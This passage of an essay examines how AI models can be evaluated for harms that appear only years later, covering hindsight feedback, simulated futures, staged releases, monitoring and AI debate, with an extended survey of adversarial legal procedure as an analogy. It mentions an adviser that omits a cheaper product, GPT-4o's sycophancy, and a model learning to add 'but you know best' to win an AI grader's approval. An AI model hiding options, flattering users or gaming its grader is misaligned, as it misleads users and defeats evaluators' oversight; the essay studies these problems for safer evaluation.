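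One of their own examples shows that a buyer can miss a harm even after seeing how a purchase turned out. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The adviser trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, which the customer bought. It met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain. The true utility was only 0.81, but the customer never learned about the cheaper model because the simulation showed only the result of the choice they made. An official who approves heavy pumping and later sees good harvests is in a similar position.

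The accuracy of hindsight feedback also depends on the length of the simulation. In their theoretical analysis, Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as the sum of benefits over time, with later benefits counting less. They prove that hindsight feedback approaches the ideal rating as the simulation gets longer. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, a two-year simulation leaves out about 90% of the total weight (0.95²), and a ten-year one leaves out about 60%. A simulation of the irrigation plan that stops after nine years would show only good harvests.

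A longer simulation can reveal costs that daily scores miss. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports that, when an AI agent ran a simulated business, optimising daily scores for restocking single items raised those scores but lowered profit over 90 days. Delivery fees, ageing stock and limited cash meant that each morning's orders affected later ones. The simulation could show this because its designers had included those connections.

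Social effects can also change the person who gives the rating. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who used the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by other people. After ten years, someone might sincerely prefer the AI's company because they had come to expect conversations to take less effort. In hindsight, the developer could learn that this person is satisfied, but not whether they would have wanted to change in this way.

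### When the adviser and the world model make the same mistake

A world model doesn't need to be very accurate to help. In the irrigation example, heavy pumping gains 12 points but loses 30 if the wells fail, while the cautious plan gains 10. If the wells fail in a share *p* of the simulated futures, heavy pumping scores 12 − 30*p* on average, so the cautious plan scores higher whenever *p* is above about 7%. Even if pumping is certain to ruin the wells, a world model that puts the risk at only 10% still leads to the right choice.

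But if the world model leaves out seawater, *p* is zero, and heavy pumping wins by 12 to 10, just as it did without a simulation. The official may also trust the plan more after watching ten years of simulated harvests.

Using the adviser's own model to simulate the result lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, but this did not test the danger, because the facts about each product were available in a table. A shared belief that the coast is safe would be harder to correct, since nobody can look up what will happen to the wells.

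One partial remedy is to use several world models. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes checking simulated users in several environments, each built on a different underlying model. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but models from different companies often make the same ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) warns that its simulator of users' reactions is useful for training but "not an oracle".

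Another remedy is to replace simulated results with real ones from the past. *ReLiveGym* (2026) has AI agents work through weeks of recorded events and scores their commitments against what happened. An agent cannot gain from a false belief about the world if the records contradict it. However, records cannot show how the world would have responded to an action that nobody took.

### Eight models before the first label

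Judging models by their real consequences would avoid these problems, but the consequences arrive too late. Suppose a harm becomes visible 24 months after people start using a model, and the developer releases a new model every three months. The first model comes out in month 0 and the eighth in month 21. The first label, meaning evidence of whether a model caused the harm, arrives in month 24, after the developer has trained eight generations without any information about this harm.

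A three-month interval between releases is realistic, since OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At three months per generation, a harm that takes ten years to appear would emerge 40 generations later.

Harm also continues after the first label arrives. If all eight models share the flaw and the developer fixes the ninth immediately, harm from the eighth will still be appearing in month 45. This delay is one reason Buhl and colleagues' safety case covers only low-stakes settings.

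It may also be unclear which model caused a harm, because someone who used the service for two years has talked to all eight models. The developer could keep some people on the first model for the whole period, but by the end the result would describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

Many outcome labels are never collected. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. About a year later, only 439 (37%) responded again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. If a second year lost people at the same rate, only about 163 would remain. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but such corrections rest on assumptions about why people leave, and someone whose life had gone badly might be less likely to answer.

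### Releasing a model in stages and monitoring its use

A developer can release a model to a small group first, so that fewer people suffer if it is harmful. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI planned to let interested users try some models and comment on them before launch, in an optional "alpha" phase. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over worrying behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

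A trial can only reveal harms that appear before it ends. A two-week trial would probably have been long enough to notice flattery. Detecting a harm that takes 24 months to appear would require a 24-month trial, during which the developer would have to hold back seven later models or release them without knowing the result.

The trial would also need many people. Suppose 5% of people lose a close friendship in any year, and a model raises this to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 31,000 people in each of two groups. If only 37% answered after a year, they would have to recruit about 84,000 per group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this, so time is the greater obstacle.

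Researchers could detect harms sooner by watching for early signs. Falling satisfaction with friends after three weeks might predict lost friendships after two years, and rising salt in groundwater near the sea might predict ruined wells. But researchers have to observe the later harm at least once to learn which early signs predict it.

Monitoring after release can reveal problems that nobody tested for. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why. The models may have changed, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. To protect privacy, they studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one month to the next. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards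 mostly work on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

Monitoring results also depend on who chooses the questions. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. Outsiders may look for harms that the developer has not considered, but their data still comes from models already in use.

### What an assisted evaluator could do before release

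The GPT-4o case suggests how an AI critic could help. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but they did not turn this into a testable claim. A critic could have suggested sycophancy as an explanation, written conversations with angry or anxious users, and compared the old and new models' replies. It could also have pointed out that users who like flattery would make the A/B results look better. In a debate about whether to release the update, one side would have had a reason to raise these points.

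All of that evidence was available before release, so OpenAI could have checked it in days. For slower harms, assistants could simulate months of conversations, search past cases for similar patterns, and suggest what to monitor after launch. People would still have to judge whether those simulations and comparisons predict what the new model will do.

The assistants also need testing before developers rely on their grades. Sharma and colleagues found that their AI grader sometimes classified responses inconsistently for no apparent reason. It also sometimes treated identical advice differently when the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". If developers trained a model on those grades, the model could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

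## The record of adversarial legal procedure

Courts have used a form of debate for centuries. In adversarial trials, which are usual in England and the United States, each party gathers its own evidence and presents it to a judge or jury that has not investigated the case. In inquisitorial trials, which are usual in continental Europe, the judge leads the investigation. Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful analogy for AI debate because experts in court explain technical details to judges and jurors who know nothing about the field. They suggest that knowing when legal arguments succeed or fail to reach the truth would help people design debates.

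### Who questions the witnesses

Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), describes how the adversarial and continental systems handle witnesses in criminal trials. A continental judge reads a file that summarises what each witness knows, asks the witness to tell the story freely, and then asks most of the questions. The parties ask a few more at the end. The parties are not supposed to prepare witnesses, and coaching one comes close to a crime.

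In an adversarial trial, each party calls its own witnesses, often after going over their testimony with them. The other party then cross-examines them. The judge may also question them, but finds it hard to ask useful questions without having read a case file.

Damaska also explains why it is hard to tell which system is more accurate. Researchers can't score real verdicts without knowing what really happened, and the trial was usually the best attempt to establish that. Most of the evidence therefore comes from economic models and laboratory trials in which the experimenters invented the facts.

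### How a trial differs from an AI debate

| | Adversarial trial | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | Each lawyer has a client to defend | Debaters choose their answers and may agree |
| Resources | One party may have far more money | Both debaters are often copies of one model |
| Evidence | Judges exclude some evidence, and parties can demand documents from each other | Developers set the rules, such as checking quotations |
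| Lying | A witness who lies under oath can go to prison | A debater who lies loses reward if the judge notices |
| Winning | A party can lose one argument and still win the case | Exposing one flaw can be enough |
| Correction | A higher court can overturn the verdict | Training can use the verdict immediately |

Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find it unnatural to let one flaw decide a debate. Suppose Bob makes an emotionally powerful point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. She should win, but the judge may still be thinking about the powerful point.

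Equal resources are an advantage of AI debate. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) compares the two procedures in an economic model, in which the adversarial one achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the inquisitorial one may still be better, because the state controls all the spending, while in the adversarial one the parties' spending on investigation is limited mainly by their own wealth. Two copies of a model have the same budget, though a company proposing an irrigation plan may still hold well records that its opponent has never seen.

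Perjury law and appeals offer little protection against bad forecasts. A hydrologist who invents a salt reading can be prosecuted, but one who sincerely predicts that the wells will stay fresh has committed no crime if they turn salty. Appeal courts mostly look for legal errors in the trial record and don't wait ten years to see which expert was right.

### When interested parties reveal what they know

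In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied how a decision maker can learn from parties who want a particular outcome. In their model, the parties can hide facts but cannot forge them. A sophisticated decision maker, who knows what each party wants and what kind of information it has, may need to hear from only one party.

For example, a company may have measured the salt in a coastal well as low, medium or high, and the official knows it has a result. A company with a low reading will show it. Silence therefore suggests a medium or high reading, so a company with a medium reading will show it too, to avoid being suspected of a high one. Only a company with a high reading stays silent, so the official can infer the reading from its silence.

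This reasoning fails if the official has no idea that anyone measured the salt. Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can then make up for the judge's lack of sophistication, provided that whenever the judge is about to make the wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and can prove that it is right. The model describes a debate about a hidden story well, but it assumes that the parties already have the facts, so it does not explain why anyone would go looking for seawater.

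Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), allows for parties who may know nothing. He compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two interested parties. He finds the adversarial procedure better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can draw the right conclusion from a party's silence.

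Suppose the company has a 90% chance of having proof if the wells are safe, and a farmers' group has a 30% chance of having proof if they are unsafe. The official starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If neither side produces proof, the wells are probably unsafe, because the company would be silent in 10% of safe cases and the farmers in 70% of unsafe ones. The chance that the wells are unsafe is then 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. An official who rules against the company whenever both sides are silent will be right 95% of the time. An official who investigates alone, with a 60% chance of finding the truth, and guesses at random otherwise will be right 80% of the time.

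Shin's arbitrator must know how well informed each party is likely to be. That is hard to judge for a harm ten years away, because a company that offers no proof that the wells will stay fresh may be hiding something or may be unable to know.

### Biased juries and selected evidence

Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi (1996) consider a much less capable audience. Their jury starts out biased and does not realise that each party presents only the evidence that helps it. They show that the jury can still reach the right conclusion if evidence is costly to find.

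Suppose, for example, that 60% of the evidence on a question favours Alice, and that she and Bob pay the same for each search and have the same amount at stake. Helpful evidence is easier for Alice to find, so she presents 36 pieces and Bob presents 24, and a jury that just counts them arrives at 60%. If the jury starts with a bias worth ten pieces in Alice's favour, she can save money by presenting only 26, and the total is still 36 to 24.

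The correction has limits. A bias worth more than 36 pieces of evidence would distort the verdict even if Alice presented nothing. If her searches cost half as much as Bob's, she will present three pieces for each of his, and the jury will arrive at 75%.

A later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), compares an adversarial court, which relies on the most favourable evidence from each side, with an idealised inquisitorial court, which uses the average of all the evidence. Neither is always better. Suppose nine wells have a salt level of 1 and the tenth has a level of 11. The average is 2, which describes the district fairly accurately but hides the salty well. An adversarial court would hear about the 1 and the 11. Their midpoint of 6 badly overstates the typical level, but the official would at least learn that one well is very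 salty.

These models assume that the evidence is genuine. In *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* (2007), Emons and Fluet let parties distort evidence at a cost, and find that each distorts less when both testify than when only one does. This supports debate over consultancy if distortion is also costly for the debaters, but a language model can invent a plausible account of the tenth year with almost no effort.

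### Why advocates may search harder

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked in 1999 how to motivate people to look for evidence when nobody can observe how hard they try. Their answer depends on paying investigators according to the decision their evidence produces.

Suppose a district can increase pumping, reduce it or leave it unchanged. One search could find evidence for more pumping, and another could find evidence for less. Each has a 40% chance of success. If both searches succeed or both fail, the district leaves pumping unchanged.

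A neutral investigator who gets paid only when the decision changes has little reason to make a second search. If each search succeeds 40% of the time, one search changes the decision 40% of the time and two change it 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because two successes cancel each other. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so the payment must be at least 12.5 times the cost of that search to make it worthwhile. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, a second search would lower the chance of payment from 60% to 48%.

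With two advocates, each gets paid when the decision goes their way. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), and one who doesn't search never wins, so a payment of about 4.2 times the cost of the search is enough to make searching worthwhile. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that advocates can be a cheaper way to get both sides investigated, even though each wants to win rather than to inform the court.

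The model assumes that the judge can verify the evidence and weigh it correctly, and that someone has already named the two causes worth investigating. Even then, paying an advocate to search for a rare harm is expensive. If a search for seawater has a 2% chance of finding any, the advocate needs a reward of at least 50 times the cost of the search, even if every discovery wins the case.

### Laboratory trials

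In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether adversarial presentation reduces a decision maker's bias. Some participants heard the facts of a case from two people, one for each side, and others heard them from one person. Prior bias affected the verdicts less when two people presented the facts.

This is useful evidence that hearing two sides helps a biased judge, but it is weak evidence about inquisitorial courts, because participants in the experiment's "inquisitorial" version only listened to someone else, whereas the judge Damaska describes reads the file and questions witnesses.

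In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, the same team (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) then asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a stabbing case with a claim of self-defence. The students bought facts with points, and each additional fact cost more. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were told to win for a client and would earn more if they did. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

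The table shows the average number of facts they bought. Each range covers two groups, one facing a lawyer who was supposed to help the court and one facing a lawyer who worked for a client.

| Share of facts helping the student's side | Students helping the court | Students working for a client |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.0 to 21.5 | 24.5 to 27.5 |
| 50% | 21.6 to 23.6 | 19.6 to 22.4 |
| 75% | 22.5 to 23.5 | 17.0 to 19.5 |

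Students acting as advocates searched significantly harder than the other students only when the facts were going against them. They searched less on average when the facts were balanced or favourable, but these differences could be due to chance. Advocates also passed along almost nothing that hurt their client, while students helping the court passed along nearly the same mix of facts as they had found.

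Together, these habits can make a weak case look stronger than it is. When two advocates faced each other, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 would have helped its case. The one with the stronger case bought 17, of which about 13 would have helped. If each passed on only the helpful facts, the weaker side would supply 35% of what the judge heard, although only 25% of the facts favoured it. This would help an official notice a real danger that had little evidence so far, but would also make a groundless warning look more serious.

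Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues tested in 2000 which procedure brings hidden facts to light. One party, who deserved to lose, knew a damaging fact. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the questioning and a referee only decided the case. In the inquisitorial version, the referee did the questioning. The result depended on what the other party knew:

- When the other party had no clue about the damaging fact, the referee's questioning uncovered more and led to more accurate decisions.
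- When the other party had a clue, adversarial questioning did better on both counts.

This is probably the most relevant courtroom experiment for delayed harms. An opponent helps when it has some idea of what to ask about. If nobody outside the company suspects a problem with the wells, an official who inquires broadly may do better than one who waits for an opponent to raise it. In the experiment, however, somebody always knew the damaging fact and could be questioned about it, while there may be nobody who knows about an unforeseen harm.

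*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) used the same data to test Shin's theory. In cases where the decisive fact never came out, decision makers did not draw conclusions from silence in the way Shin's model assumes. Adversarial decision makers were also more inclined to divide the disputed money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory would suggest. Such a compromise may be tolerable in a dispute over money, but an aquifer could still be ruined if pumping were only halved. In a 2004 version of the analysis, Block and Parker reported that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the decisive fact stayed hidden.

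### Frankel, Langbein and partisan experts

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, argued in 1975 that the American system ranks truth too low among its goals. Lawyers try to win, often by concealing facts. A judge could correct them only by knowing the case, which the system prevents. Frankel wanted lawyers to have a stronger duty to disclose important facts, including those that hurt their clients.

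Defenders of the system replied that partisan investigation is a way of finding the truth. A few years earlier, the law professor Monroe Freedman, whom Lind and colleagues quote, had described the idea that all the relevant facts are most likely to come out if a skilled advocate on each side investigates from a partisan point of view. Lind's experiment partly supports this, since advocates searched harder when they were losing, but it also supports Frankel, because they hid what they found.

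John Langbein's *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985) compared American courts with German ones, where judges lead the fact-gathering and usually choose the experts. Langbein argued that this avoids coached witnesses and experts hired for their opinions. Critics answered that his comparison was too general and gave too little detail about how German courts work in practice. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) also reject a simple contrast between party-led and judge-led fact-finding. They think the important differences are in what the parties do before trial, how they obtain evidence from each other, how involved the judge is, and how the court examines witnesses. They think each system has advantages in cost and in finding the truth, and ask whether the two could be combined.

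Later experiments support Langbein's worry about experts. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes a study in which 118 experts attended two days of training on assessing sex offenders. When participants came back to do what they thought was paid consulting work, they all received the same four files, but half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. The "prosecution" experts tended to give the offenders higher risk scores, although both groups used the same standard scales.

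Arguing for one side also biases lawyers. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2019) randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, the students had become too optimistic about their side's chances, and an attempt to correct this bias did not remove it. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review, concludes that playing an adversarial role distorts how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe.

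Cross-examination is less effective against a biased expert than against a liar, because the expert's answers are sincere and may be consistent. The files in the UVA Health study described events that had already happened, whereas a hydrologist forecasting the tenth year has more room for judgement and therefore for this kind of bias.

### Predicting violence in *Barefoot v. Estelle*

Courts sometimes have to predict what will happen. In 1978, a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To sentence him to death, the jury also had to find, beyond a reasonable doubt, a probability that he would commit further violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society.

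The prosecution called two psychiatrists who had never examined Barefoot. Each heard a long description of a hypothetical man with Barefoot's history and gave an opinion. One of them, James Grigson, placed him "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopaths and testified that the chance of future violence was "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury deliberated for an hour and chose the death penalty.

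In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution allowed psychiatrists to testify about future dangerousness. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, argued that courts already make such predictions when they set bail or grant parole. He added that jurors may predict dangerousness without expert help, so excluding psychiatrists in particular would make little sense. Above all, he argued, the defence could cross-examine the experts and call its own. The American Psychiatric Association considered these predictions unreliable. The majority acknowledged this, but replied that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and trusted the adversary process to sort reliable evidence from unreliable.

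Barefoot's own trial is poor support for that trust. His lawyer asked the psychiatrists about studies showing that such predictions often fail. One said he knew many of the studies and disagreed with them. Grigson said he was unfamiliar with most of them. He also said that only a "small minority group" accepted their conclusions, and that the American Psychiatric Association was not part of it. The association later told the Supreme Court that it did accept them. The defence called no expert to contradict Grigson. Texas law provided $500 for investigation and expert testimony when a defendant could not pay. At a hearing in 1982, long after the jury had decided, a psychiatrist testified that a doctor who claimed to be 100% sure without examining anyone would be thrown off the hospital staff.

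Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, relied on research showing that two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong. He argued that anyone with the relevant statistics could do at least as well, and that psychiatrists tended to predict violence too often, perhaps because they feared being blamed if someone they cleared later attacked another person. Blackmun also doubted that cross-examination could undo the effect of a wrong prediction, because jurors give special weight to testimony that sounds scientific. Barefoot's four earlier convictions were all for nonviolent offences, so the research linking repeated violence to future violence did not apply to him.

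A forecast that is right one time in three can still be useful. In the irrigation example, the official should reject heavy pumping if the chance of ruined wells is above about 7%, so a warning with a one-in-three chance of being true would be enough reason to reject it. That chance is far too low to justify a death sentence. The jury needed to know that the figure was closer to 33% than to 100%, and the adversarial process did not make this clear to them.

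Later research also counts against the predictions. James Marquart, Sheldon Ekland-Olson and Jonathan Sorensen (1989) followed Texas prisoners whom juries had judged dangerous but who had left death row when their sentences changed. These prisoners were no more violent than similar murderers with life sentences. In 2004 the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, reported on 155 prisoners whom the state's experts had called dangerous. About 5% had committed a serious assault in prison. The organisation had an interest in the result. Prison security also prevents some violence, so these men might have been more dangerous outside, but Grigson had said that Barefoot would be violent in prison as well.

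Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody could find out whether the prediction about him was true. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, 2024) calls the ruling in his case the most criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court required federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. *Daubert* interpreted federal evidence rules and did not overturn *Barefoot*, but it relies less on cross-examination alone.

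### Merger trials and what happened to prices

Merger trials offer a better chance to check a court's forecast. When American authorities ask a court to block a merger, economists for each side predict its effect on prices. If the merger goes ahead, researchers can later compare the merged company's prices with those of similar companies that did not merge.

For example, California tried to stop Sutter Health from merging with Summit Medical Center, a hospital in Oakland. The state argued that the two would face too little competition. The hospitals replied that patients could go elsewhere in the region, and in 2000 a federal court refused to block the merger. In a study published in 2011, more than a decade after the ruling, Steven Tenn, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found that Summit's price increase was among the largest of any comparable hospital in California.

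Experts who disagree may also give judges little help. In 2020, Judge Victor Marrero allowed the competing mobile phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint to merge. He wrote that the two sides' expert evidence largely cancelled out, and he gave considerable weight to how the companies' executives were likely to behave, which he judged partly from their testimony. An official who hears two capable hydrologists disagree about the wells may likewise have to decide which one seems more trustworthy.

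Price studies can improve later trials. After losing a series of hospital cases in the 1990s, the FTC studied mergers that had gone ahead and found that some had led to large price increases. The research also exposed weaknesses in a common method for determining which hospitals compete, the kind of question that had decided the Sutter case. The agency's economists changed their methods, and the FTC later won several hospital cases.

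Researchers cannot use price studies to check a court's decision to block a merger, because the merger never takes place. Even for completed mergers, they have to assume that without the merger, prices would have moved as they did at the comparison companies.

A district that wanted to learn from the courts could pay an independent hydrologist to oppose each irrigation plan, with access to the company's well records. It could also appoint a neutral expert in case neither side is aware of the danger. It could exclude forecasts made with untested methods and require both sides to state probabilities that others can score later.
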